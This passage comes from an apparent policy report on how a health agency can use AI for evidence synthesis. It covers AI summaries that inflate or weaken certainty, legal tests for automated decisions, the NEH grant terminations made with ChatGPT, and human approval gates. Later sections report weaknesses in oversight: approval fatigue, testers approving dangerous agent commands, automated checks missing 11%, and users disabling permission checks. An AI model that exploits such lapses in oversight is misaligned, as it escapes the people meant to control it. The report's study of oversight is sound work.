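| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

In the radiology sentences, all three models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. GPT-5.4 did the opposite in the news sentences. Another language model judged these changes. Its ratings were closer to the human average than a typical person's, but people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds.

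The agency's work is closer to a test that Belem and colleagues ran on whole abstracts with five mostly smaller models. The models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers have not fully validated this test. Changes can also build up with repeated rewriting. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after paraphrasing them once and 40% after paraphrasing them five times. At the agency, AI might rewrite a finding for a study summary, then a synthesis, a recommendation and a briefing, so each document should start from the checked results, not from the previous document.

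Prompts help only partly. Instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty reduced the share of altered news sentences from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors were more evenly split between those that were too confident and those that were too cautious. Adjusting a model's settings is no more dependable. Peters and Chin-Yee found less overgeneralisation when they removed most of the randomness from a model's output, but Belem and colleagues found that doing so increased changes in certainty.

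A prompt can also make a model too cautious. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 8%. When prompted only to polish the text, the model added almost no unsupported qualifications. Two doctoral students checked its work against the full papers and found that the retractions mostly corrected overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. AI reviewers gave the more heavily qualified versions higher scores, while human readers found them harder to follow.

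The wording of a request can thus affect how convincing the evidence looks to the agency's board. The specification should fix the prompt for summaries, and someone should test it on studies whose findings the agency already knows well. A person has to judge the results, because *Faithful by Design* (2026), which covers 1,800 AI summaries of clinical trials, concludes that the failure with the most serious clinical consequences was also the hardest for automated measures to detect.

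### The judgements inside a summary

Even a summary that reports every study faithfully depends on choices the studies don't settle, such as which outcomes count. Suppose someone would develop symptoms at 68 and die at 70. If screening finds the disease at 63 and treatment doesn't help, the person still dies at 70 but counts as having survived for five years after diagnosis. A summary that opens with five-year survival would make the screening programme look successful, while one that opens with deaths would not, though both could be accurate.

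Another choice is how to weigh studies that conflict. Suppose the agency has five trials. A very large one finds no effect on deaths (a risk ratio of 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.10). Four small ones each find 40% fewer deaths (0.6, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.98). There are two standard ways to combine them:

| Method | Assumption | Combined risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
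|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect | Every trial estimates the same true effect, so the large trial dominates | 0.93 | 0.85 to 1.02 |
| Random effects | The true effect varies between trials, so the small ones count for more | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.96 |

The first method suggests a 7% reduction that could be due to chance, and the second a 30% reduction that probably is not. Software can calculate both correctly, but the statistician has to ask why the small trials differ. They may have tested people at higher risk, or small trials that found little effect may have gone unpublished. An AI system that writes "most trials found a benefit" has also chosen a way to weigh the evidence, by counting trials, but there is no formula to alert readers to that choice.

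The last choice is how certain to sound, and careful people disagree about this too. The preprint of Gartlehner's extraction study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concludes that a language model "can improve accuracy of data extraction and save time". The published version reports almost identical figures but concludes that AI assistance "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative" to human-only methods. An AI system could summarise either version faithfully, and the board's impression could depend on which one it summarised.

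When AI summarises a single study for the agency, it should read the full text, not just the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The test covered one model and one publisher.

### Letting AI draft, or keeping it to tables and quotations

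Existing rules, including ARISMA and the joint statement from Cochrane and its partners, let AI draft a synthesis if people take responsibility for the result. For example, in the meta-analysis *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, Claude Opus 4.8 helped rank records, check extracted data, compute the statistics and draft the text. The human author made the final judgements, and the disclosure states that the model "did not generate the scientific conclusions".

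That boundary is hard to maintain in practice. A model that drafts the results section determines which findings come first and which share a sentence, so the draft may suggest a conclusion before the author has reached one. The arrangement also relies on the author checking the draft closely.

For *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, a system in which AI agents draft each part of a review and a person must approve each part before the work continues. After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated how far they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two (35%) gave a score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and 19 (30%) gave a 1 or 2.

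The trust scores reflect what people said after a short trial, not what they would do in a real review. Nobody completed a review, and the researchers did not record whether anyone checked a source. People who reported high trust might also still check. Even so, a third of the group expressed high trust in unchecked text from a system they had only just tried. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort where an error would do most harm, for example by making the reviewer open a cited source before approving a conclusion.

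A stricter rule would confine AI to filling in tables and selecting quotations, and leave the prose to people. Neither ARISMA nor the joint statement includes such a rule. It would make AI's work easier to check, because people could trace each cell or quotation to a specific passage in a study. Exact quotations would also preserve hedges such as "may" or "probably". But AI would still choose the quotations and could pick the most confidently worded sentence in each paper. People, who also exaggerate, would have to write the whole synthesis.

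The best arrangement for the agency is probably between the two, and the order of work probably matters more than how much text AI writes. Before AI drafts anything, the methodologist and the statistician could write one sentence for each outcome in the protocol, including harms, stating the size of the effect and how certain it is. They could use a fixed scale of wording, such as "reduces", "probably reduces" and "may reduce". AI could then draft the surrounding text from the checked tables, but it would have to copy these sentences word for word, as with frozen claims, and simple software could confirm that it had.

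## Where a recommendation becomes a decision

The health agency's board can use a checked synthesis to learn what a screening programme would do, but not whether to fund it. Somebody has to turn the finding into a proposal, and the form of that proposal can leave the board with very little to decide.

### How advice settles a matter

Suppose the board receives only one proposal, to offer the test every two years to everyone aged 50 to 70, with costs, a staffing plan and a start date. The board can refuse, but nobody has costed targeted screening, so refusing means months of further work or no programme at all. Members who would have preferred targeted screening may well vote for the proposal anyway.

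The order of a ranked list depends on how much weight each criterion gets, even though a list looks more open than a single recommendation. In this example, software gives each of two programmes a score out of ten on three criteria, and the board can fund only one programme.

| Programme | Deaths prevented | Harms avoided | Affordability | Total (weights 60/20/20) | Total (weights 50/25/25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
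| Everyone aged 50 to 70 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| People at higher risk | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

Reducing the weight on deaths prevented by ten percentage points reverses the order. No study can establish which weights are right. If the weights came from a model's default settings, the board would be approving a choice that none of its members made.

Many committees pass routine items in a batch by default, unless a member asks to discuss one. If the agency handled AI-drafted renewals of existing programmes this way, each renewal would take effect unless somebody objected in time, which is level 6 on Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's scale. The number of renewals the board discussed might then depend on the length of the agenda.

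Choosing a cut-off score can decide thousands of cases at once. If the board chose targeted screening, software might estimate each resident's ten-year risk of the disease, and the agency might invite everyone at 2% or above. If 20,000 residents reach 2% and 35,000 reach 1.5%, whoever chooses between those cut-offs decides whether 15,000 people are invited. A nurse who later approves the invitation letters has no say in the cut-off, however carefully she reads them.

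These effects don't depend on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a board that checked the output carefully would still lack a costed alternative and rely on the weights behind the recommendation.

### Separating facts from values

Health agencies already have a tool for keeping such choices visible. GRADE, an international working group of methodologists, published its evidence-to-decision framework in 2016. A panel works through about a dozen criteria, such as the size of the benefits and the cost, before agreeing on a recommendation. For each criterion, it records its judgement, the research evidence and any other considerations.

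Most of GRADE's criteria mix facts and values, and GRADE does not sort them into one or the other. The agency could split each criterion into a part that can be answered with studies and a part that somebody has to judge.

| Criterion | What evidence can show | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of the problem | How many people get the disease and die of it | Whether it deserves money before other diseases |
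| Benefits | How many deaths the programme prevents | Whether that number is large enough to matter |
| Harms | How many people have treatment they did not need | How bad that is for them |
| Certainty | How far bias or chance could explain the results | How much doubt is acceptable before spending money |
| People's values | How patients weigh the outcomes in surveys | Whose view counts when patients disagree |
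| Balance of effects | The benefits and harms side by side | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms |
| Cost | The price of the programme, and of each death prevented | The most that the agency should pay |
| Equity | Which groups take up the offer | How much total benefit to give up for a fairer spread |
| Acceptability | Who objects, and why | Whether the objections should stop the programme |
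| Feasibility | How many nurses are available | Whether to hire more, wait or start smaller |

AI could most easily slip in a value judgement in the row on the balance of effects. Suppose the synthesis estimates that offering the test to 10,000 people prevents 18 deaths over ten years and leads to 90 people having treatment they did not need. That is five unneeded treatments for each death prevented. A board member who would accept up to ten would fund the programme, and one who would accept no more than three would reject it, although both believe the same numbers. An AI system that writes "the benefits outweigh the harms" has judged, without saying so, that preventing one death is worth five unneeded treatments.

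The strength of a recommendation is also a judgement. GRADE panels can recommend for or against an option, strongly or conditionally. Under GRADE's guidance, policymakers can adopt a strong recommendation in most situations, while a conditional one calls for substantial debate. The word "strong" in a draft therefore signals to the board that there is little to discuss.

The table suggests how the agency could divide the work. AI can fill in the middle column, with a page reference for each entry, and leave the last column blank for the advisory group. The group's chair then takes the most contested judgements, probably the balance of harms and the maximum cost, to the board. The middle column still needs checking, because a row that lists ten studies on deaths and one on anxiety after a false alarm could sway the judgement beside it.

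### What the law counts as an automated decision

Legislators and judges have had to define when advice becomes a decision, mostly to protect individuals from outcomes that no person really chose. Their tests differ, and an example helps to compare them. Suppose the agency buys its risk scores from an outside supplier, and anyone who scores below 2% gets no invitation. Each week a nurse approves a list of several thousand people to exclude, and she has never changed a name on it.

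Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The agency might reply that the decision isn't solely automated because a nurse makes it.

The leading case on that kind of argument is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

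The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried that if the score were only preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain it and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. An organisation may use such a score only if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law did both.

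Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behave. The score might not count as one if a bank often lent to people with low scores. The CJEU gave no figure for how often would be enough.

The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". In Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, lawyers explain that a person must be able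 to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The nurse formally has that authority, but approving thousands of names without reading them is not the active and genuine involvement the article calls for.

An appeals desk would not turn the agency's automated decisions into human ones. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from intervention, a review that somebody can request afterwards. It lists intervention as a safeguard for automated decisions. The agency would face further restrictions because its scores use health data. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the more relaxed British rules apply when no such sensitive data is involved.

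The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems instead of single decisions. It lists high-risk uses, among them systems with which public authorities assess people's eligibility for essential services, including health care. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Suppliers can claim the exemption for four kinds of task:

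- a narrow procedural task;
- improving work that a person has already finished;
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing, searching or translating files.

The exemption for preparatory work never covers a system that profiles individuals, and predicting a person's health from personal data is profiling. A supplier of health risk scores therefore can't claim the exemption by calling the scores preparation, a description SCHUFA could also have used for its own scores.

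The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as this one, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. AI can meet this definition even when people take part in the decision, and even when its output is only one of several principal bases. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for such systems, including testing before use, human oversight and a way to appeal.

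The table shows how each test might apply if the agency were subject to it. In the last column, the nurse reads every file and often overrules the score.

| Test | Nurse approves lists unread | Nurse reads files and often overrules |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | The score is probably a decision, and unlawful without an exception | The score is probably only advice |
| UK law | Solely automated, so the safeguards and the health data rules apply | Outside the rules on automated decisions |
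| EU AI Act | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | The same, because the system profiles people |
| M-25-21 | High-impact | Probably still high-impact, if the score remains a main reason |

The nurse's work matters a great deal under the GDPR and UK law but hardly at all under the AI Act. An agency in an EU country could satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR by giving her more time and still have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties.

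None of the three European tests would cover the board's vote on the programme itself, even if AI wrote the recommendation and the board adopted it unread, because the vote does not assess any particular resident. Only the American memorandum might cover it, because of its effect on health. For most decisions that rest on research, organisations therefore have to define for themselves where advice becomes a decision.

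### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The fullest public record of AI labels leading to outcomes comes from a lawsuit over the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds scholarship. In early April 2025, officials ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholars and their associations sued. The federal judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to establish how the officials had chosen the grants.

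NEH staff first rated grants awarded since January 2021 by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump's executive orders had targeted. The ratings were low, medium, high or "not applicable". Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had created to cut spending, then took over the review. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "equality".

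Fox used ChatGPT to review grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted each grant's short description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concert tapes. The question's wording helps to explain these answers. It set a very low cut-off, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to a broad term that nobody has defined.

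Fox combined ChatGPT's answers and the staff ratings into lists that gave a yes or no and a "DEI rationale" for each grant. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, received the lists but did not learn that ChatGPT had written rationales in them. He urged DOGE to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE then sent termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

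WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that government lawyers defended the cuts as a legal way to carry out the president's directives and reduce spending. They also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this on 7 May 2026, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had described ChatGPT's answers as an intermediary step, but the government could not point to one grant that he had kept after disagreeing with a "yes". Without needing a law on AI, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

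ChatGPT's judgment that a grant related to DEI seems to have been enough to end it, since Cavanaugh agreed in testimony that nothing related to DEI could go on the "keep" list. Grants it did not flag had little protection, because DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared only about 40. McMahon found that officials ended 1,057 grants solely because the process had marked them as DEI, which leaves roughly 400 that they ended for other reasons. Not all 1,057 depended on ChatGPT, because the lists also contained the staff's ratings. In many cases ChatGPT may have supplied a reason for a cut that officials already wanted. That is still a serious problem, because McDonald saw a specific reason beside each grant and could not tell that nobody had studied the project to reach it.

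Following advice nearly every time is not always a fault. Adam Wolfson, a long-serving NEH official, testified that the agency's chairs normally accept more than 90% of the recommendations from its advisory council. Panels of experts and NEH staff have reviewed those proposals before the council sees them, and the law gives the final choice to the chair. The DOGE process had no such expert review and no chair who could refuse.

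Of the four legal tests, "a principal basis", from M-25-21, fits this case best. The GDPR and UK rules protect people, while many of the grants went to organisations, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention research grants. M-25-21 is dated 3 April 2025, just as the last notices went out, but the 2024 memorandum it replaced used the same phrase.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not order immediate payment of the money, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, runs to late August, and the latest ruling it lists is a 5 August order reserving 2.5% of the grant money for possible legal fees.

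The appeal could go either way. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to review a similar case, leaving in place an injunction that protects some researchers' grants on free-speech grounds. But another appeals court had lifted an injunction against the same executive orders (The Legal 500, *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review*, 2026).

### When a team loses track of who decided

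The NEH emails show who was in charge, but in ordinary teamwork a decision can pass to AI without anyone noticing. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four researchers 100 minutes to take a project from first idea to written paper. The teams could use Claude, Claude Code, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked. A silent observer in each team logged its exchanges with AI and whether the team accepted, modified or rejected the output, or left the matter unresolved.

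The observers logged 33 exchanges, in which teams accepted one output and modified five. The log does not record what teams did in the other 27. Sankaran and Banerjee also list as a failure that researchers "silently delegated" the research question to Claude within the first ten minutes. This was probably the session's most important choice, and no one appears to have made it deliberately.

Much of the work happened in private sessions between one person and one model. Claude drafted a summary of hypotheses for one team, but it was full of unexplained acronyms and other members struggled to follow it. In another team, one member combined everybody's results "subjectively". Two teams admitted that they had pressed ahead instead of vetting what they had. One of them took back some control after about half an hour by deciding to design its experiment without AI.

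The study cannot show that AI caused any of this, because every team used it and 100 minutes is a very tight deadline for a paper. Sankaran and Banerjee stress that a blank in the log does not prove that nobody evaluated the output, since the observers may have been overloaded or someone may have made the decision on their own screen. No one independently rated the finished work, either. But the observers were in the room and their only task was to watch, yet for most outputs they left no record of what the team decided, and a board reading a report months later would have far less information.

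Sankaran and Banerjee propose tools that record who owns each decision, and predict that teams using them would have more disputes about changing course. Such disputes would be a good sign if they meant that people had noticed a choice. The health agency could get some of the benefit without new software by naming in its specification the person who sets the weights.

### Should AI recommend at all?

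The agency's specification bars AI from making recommendations for its screening programme. The main argument for this rule is that a recommendation contains value judgements, and the board has to answer for them. A board member who weighs 18 deaths against 90 unneeded treatments can explain the choice to a patient and can lose the post over it. McDonald took a similar view of his own agency's work, testifying that AI was not an appropriate tool for identifying grants to end.

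A first draft can also steer its readers, as AI-drafted summaries can. If the advisory group starts with its own column blank, its members have to find their own reasons, and their disagreements are more likely to reach the board.

Supporters of AI recommendations can reply that a ban leaves hidden value judgements to the person who writes the draft, whose weights may be just as hard to see. Software can rerun the comparison with different weights in seconds, which no committee can do. A board with ten pages of tables and no proposal may follow the member who speaks first. A ban could also lead staff to secretly ask a chatbot for a recommendation and present it as their own.

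For decisions about individuals, open automation can be better than token approval. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which is about recruitment, lets employers choose between involving people meaningfully and automating fully with the required safeguards. A resident who is openly left out of screening by software, but gets an explanation and the right to have somebody review the case, may be better off than one whose name a nurse approved without reading it.

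The case against AI recommendations is stronger when a decision is hard to reverse and depends on contested values, as the screening programme does. It is weak for something like the layout of an invitation letter, which the agency can change next month. Even for the programme, AI could write useful conditional recommendations that a complete ban would rule out, such as "Leaving cost aside, the figures favour the programme if preventing one death is worth more than five unneeded treatments, and count against it otherwise." The board would then have to make that value judgement, which no study can settle. In the specification, the "AI must not" entry for this step would change from proposing an outcome to proposing one without stating the value judgement it depends on.

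## Approval by people, and when it works

Someone has to accept whatever AI drafts for the health agency. An approval gate is a point where work cannot continue until a named person has decided. Gates are easy to add to a specification, but people often approve work without looking closely, and they sometimes overrule AI when it is right.

### The parts of a gate

The timing of a person's review determines what it can prevent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common arrangements. An agent can ask for approval before it acts, act and then show the result before continuing, or work alone until something triggers a stop, such as sensitive data or an irreversible action. Approval beforehand suits an email to a study's authors because it can't be unsent, while review afterwards is enough for a draft.

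The agency also has to decide what the reviewer sees, which answers the reviewer can give, and what happens after a refusal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing an approval gate by following one proposed action through it, a test the author's own approval queue failed. The tester checks whether the reviewer receives the necessary evidence, whether a refusal blocks every route to the action, and whether a modified action needs fresh approval.

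Changes made after approval are easy to overlook. If the head of the review approves a protocol on Monday and an agent rewords an eligibility rule on Tuesday, the approval no longer covers the rules in use.

The agency might put its three most important gates at these points:

| Gate | Place | What the reviewer sees | Possible answers | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question (head of the review) | Before the search | The protocol, and the wordings and comparisons that the team rejected | Approve, amend or send back | Nobody runs the search |
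| Analysis plan (statistician) | Before anyone sees a result | Each claim, the comparison that tests it, and a plain description of the script | Approve, amend or send back | The script does not run on the real data |
| Report (chair of the advisory group) | Before the board receives it | The synthesis, any unresolved disagreements, and every change since the earlier gates | Approve, approve with a stated reservation, send back or stop | Work returns to the faulty step, and all later approvals lapse |

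The statistician decides before seeing any results, unlike the person at the fidelity audit's second decision point.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study by Green that compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers. The study concluded that people generally could not do what the policies required of them.

### An experiment with three gates

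Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested approval gates on whole research projects. They built HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system in which AI agents take a social science dataset from a first question to a draft paper. A person must approve the research question, the identification strategy (the reasoning that lets a study claim one thing caused another) and publication.

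HLER also limits the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to proposing questions, criticising strategies and writing the text, while fixed code builds the datasets and runs the statistics. In the comparison system, the same model also wrote the code for the data and statistics, and there were no gates.

Zhu and colleagues ran each system 25 times on each of four datasets, for a total of 200 runs. Three experts judged whether each project was feasible with the available data, whether its identification strategy was credible, and whether its text matched its results.

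| Share of runs | Gates and fixed code | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | 17% | 63% |
| Identification not credible | 35% | 69% |
| Text inconsistent with the results | 22% | 71% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

Another 80 runs on two of the datasets tested the gates and the fixed code separately. The table shows the failure rate over 20 runs for each combination.

| | Gates | No gates |
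|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Code written by AI | 0.45 | 0.70 |

In the main experiment, the failure rate fell most on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, from 88% to 16%. It fell least on a modern survey of older Chinese adults, from 64% to 20%. A PubMed search returned more than 5,000 results for the survey and only two for the registers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their arrangement helps most when the model is working with unfamiliar material. That is plausible, but four datasets are too few to establish it.

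### What counted as a failure

With gates, 35 of 100 runs lacked a credible identification strategy. Only 16 counted as failures, because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person at a gate refused to approve the paper over a flaw.

One such run was a study of whether a health insurance scheme for rural China had reduced inflammation. The study compared rural residents with urban ones, but trends in the two groups already differed before the scheme began. The AI played this down in its early drafts. At the last gate, the person refused to approve publication.

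Not counting refusals as failures is reasonable up to a point, since the agency would also prefer no report to a wrong one. But a gate that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how many papers the gates stopped or how many sound ones came out. Without gates or fixed code, 28 of 100 runs had no failure. With both, between 26 and 65 runs could have met all three criteria, depending on how many failed on more than one. The true figure is probably nearer 65, because in the other system mostly the same runs failed on every criterion. The share of projects with weak identification fell by about half, which is a better guide to the quality of the work than the drop in the failure rate from 72% to 16%.

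The gates also account for only part of the improvement. Across all rows of the smaller experiment, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 failed without them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. With fixed code, 11 of 40 runs failed, compared with 23 of 40 without it, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in fifty. The experiment is therefore better evidence for taking calculation away from the language model than for human approval, even though the scoring favours the gates.

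It is also unclear who made the decisions at the gates. The paper and its appendices refer only to "the human PI" (principal investigator), without naming anyone or saying how many people filled the role or whether they were the authors. The paper also mentions "gate-specific approval agents", which ran only in the system with gates, so software may have played some part in the approvals. Nobody measured how long the decisions took. The three experts were not supposed to know which system had produced a run, but some records from the gated system end with a documented refusal, which would have revealed the system.

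### How much oversight to spend at a gate

Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for dividing a person's oversight between a gate at one stage and general supervision of the project:

λ\* = (1/ψA) log(χnψA/ψZ)

- **λ\*** is the best share of the person's effort to spend at the gate, from 0 to 1.
- **n** is the number of candidate outputs that AI produces at that stage, such as alternative research questions.
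- **ψA** is how much a unit of effort achieves at the gate.
- **ψZ** is how much the same effort achieves as general supervision.
- **χ** describes how the quality of the candidates varies. When it is high, they are all similar. When it is low, a few are much better than the rest.
- **log** is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from balancing two effects. In the model, general supervision multiplies the quality of the output by e^(ψZ(1 − λ)), where λ is the share of effort spent at the gate. Handling many candidates reduces quality through a burden of χn × e^(−ψAλ), which shrinks as more effort goes to the gate. Moving effort to the gate therefore reduces supervision at a rate of ψZ and the burden at a rate of χnψA × e^(−ψAλ). The best share makes these rates equal.

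Suppose ψA is 3 and both ψZ and χ are 1. With one candidate, the person should spend log(3)/3, or 0.37, of their effort at the gate. With four candidates, the share rises to log(12)/3, or 0.83. With seven, the formula gives slightly more than 1, so the person should spend all their effort at the gate. If χnψA is no larger than ψZ, the best share is zero and the stage should have no gate. This would happen with a single candidate if effort at the gate achieved no more than general supervision.

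The model is highly stylised. Zhu and colleagues did not measure ψA or ψZ for real reviewers. More candidates call for a larger share only because the model assumes that each one adds to the burden. The model predicts that gates help most when the material is unfamiliar to the AI, but the formula has no term for familiarity. The agency could not use the formula to plan anyone's working time. The model is still a useful reminder that an agent offering twenty versions of a question makes more work for the head of the review than one offering two.

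The formula also treats ψA as fixed. In practice, people at a gate tend to achieve less as the requests pile up.

### How approval becomes a habit

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. At the agency, a reviewer might accept a wrong "exclude", or fail to consider overdiagnosis because the AI's summary did not mention it.

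Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and made many mistakes, so these figures can't be used to predict how radiologists would perform with a real product.

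The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from AI when doing so took more work. If a gate lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a written explanation for refusal, they will therefore tend to approve.

When people are asked for approval repeatedly, they can stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

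A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers may have taken less care than they would with their own files. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been people who clicked faster. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check missed 11%.

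Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

People who do look closely may still miss the fault without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent, whose code sometimes contained a defect that passed the supplied checks. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason for the agency to trust an approval.

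Researchers who distrust AI may check the wrong things. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026), 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, thought aloud while they explored the literature with AI. Seven noticed that the tools sounded confident whether or not a question had a clear answer, which made it hard to know what to check. All 15 relied on signs of credibility, such as whether they knew a paper's authors, and eight repeatedly verified details such as names, years and citations.

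Such checks can expose an invented reference, but not a missing trial or a comparison between the wrong groups. Gautam and Choi conclude that AI often added to the researchers' mental work. Their study is too small to show how common these habits are, but it suggests that reviewers at an approval gate should be told what to check, not just told to be careful.

### The arithmetic of reviewer time

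AI can produce work much faster than people can review it. One HLER run costs $0.80 to $1.50 and takes 20 to 25 minutes, so a single copy running day and night would complete 58 to 72 projects a day. If a person spent a total of one hour on each project across all three gates, reviewing one day's output would take seven to nine working days. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that the volume of AI's output could overwhelm reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for them to understand.

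The agency's extraction forms present the same problem on a smaller scale. They hold about 7,400 entries, so a reviewer who has to approve them all in an eight-hour day has four seconds for each. At 30 seconds each, the review would take 62 hours. Checking only the 500 numbers behind the main results, at three minutes each, would take 25 hours and may be a better use of the time.

Careful review seems to take longer. Dissanayake's participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went to repairing the defect. Still, a manager who allows six minutes per task probably prevents much of the work that finds defects.

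Accuracy alone is not enough to predict how much human review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 outputs. When the agency compares tools, it should measure the hours of checking each one needs to reach the board's threshold.

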